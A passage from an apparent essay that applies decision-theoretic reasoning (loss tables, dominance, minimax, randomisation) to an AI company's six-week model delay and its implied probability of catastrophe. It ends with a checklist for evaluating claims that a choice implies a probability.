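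This is close to the real disagreement between Amodei and some critics. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the danger very small would take many years of slower development, probably with international coordination. The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that careless developers can make the danger much worse, but considers Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate. Both would presumably give more weight to the second state than Amodei does. Amodei could respond by giving more weight to the third or by removing the last column, since he calls a pause infeasible as well as undesirable. Removing that column would leave only the lower limit.

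The AI Futures Project also modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which it thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay. By comparison, Lifland reports that Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a frontier model for capabilities research would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

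The estimate of two to three days weakens the argument that the delay would gain time for the world. But the stated reasons for the delay were to prevent a theft and to make this particular model safer, and the estimate is not evidence about whether six weeks of work would do either. If the work could never prevent a disaster, we would have to remove the first state, and proceeding would then dominate the delay.

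Some readers doubted that the delay hurt Anthropic much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have been about to use the time and computing power for later stages of training anyway. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the loss from the delay were 1 instead of 10, the lower limits in the table would fall to 1 point and 0.01 points, so the delay would imply less about the danger.

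So the claim that the delay implies a high probability of disaster fails several checks. The critic has to invent the losses, and changing one of them moves the lower limit on that probability by a factor of 100. Without an agreed ceiling on how bad a disaster could be, the limit can be arbitrarily close to zero. The delay passes the dominance check as long as six weeks might be enough, and it has supporting priors even if the company cannot randomise. But those priors constrain how much each action changes the chance of disaster, not the chance itself.

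The inference to belief also fails. Anthropic describes a standard it wants to meet before training, and a company can adopt a standard without calculating odds. Amodei also presents the company's voluntary measures as a demonstration of the principles he wants in law, a benefit the table leaves out. Minimax cannot explain the choice, at least on this list of states. A minimax chooser that could not randomise would proceed, because the highest loss from proceeding is 100, compared with 110 and 140 for the other options. One that could randomise would toss a fair coin between proceeding and pausing for years, which limits its expected loss to 70.

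The Forecasting Research Institute cites Amodei as estimating a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, so nobody needs to infer his opinion from the delay. But we can't tell from that estimate whether the delay was worthwhile, because someone could put the overall chance at 25% and think that six more weeks of work on one model would hardly change it.

### A checklist for "your choice implies a probability of X"

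1. Write out the table. List the actions that were really available and the states that the choice could not change, then give a loss for each combination. Note which losses come from the chooser and which from the critic.
2. Look for dominance. If the chosen action is at least as good as every alternative in every state, any probability supports it. If another option dominates it, criticise the choice for that and leave probability out.
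3. Calculate the whole interval. Compare the choice with every alternative, since one comparison may give a lower limit and another an upper limit. Unless the two limits meet, the choice does not imply a single X.
4. Check for randomisation. If no probability survives all the comparisons, find out whether the chooser could have used a lottery or a mixture of measures. If not, the choice may be admissible without implying any odds.
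5. Look for infinity. With endless states, there may be only priors that nearly support the choice. With losses that have no ceiling, the lowest probability that supports caution may be zero.
6. Vary the inputs. Repeat the calculation with other defensible losses, error rates and lists of states, and keep only the conclusions that hold in all of them.
7. Ask for separate evidence of belief. The chooser's own statements, or other choices that fit the same prior, can provide it. Otherwise, tell the chooser which option would be better if the probability were outside the interval, and let them say whether they think it is.
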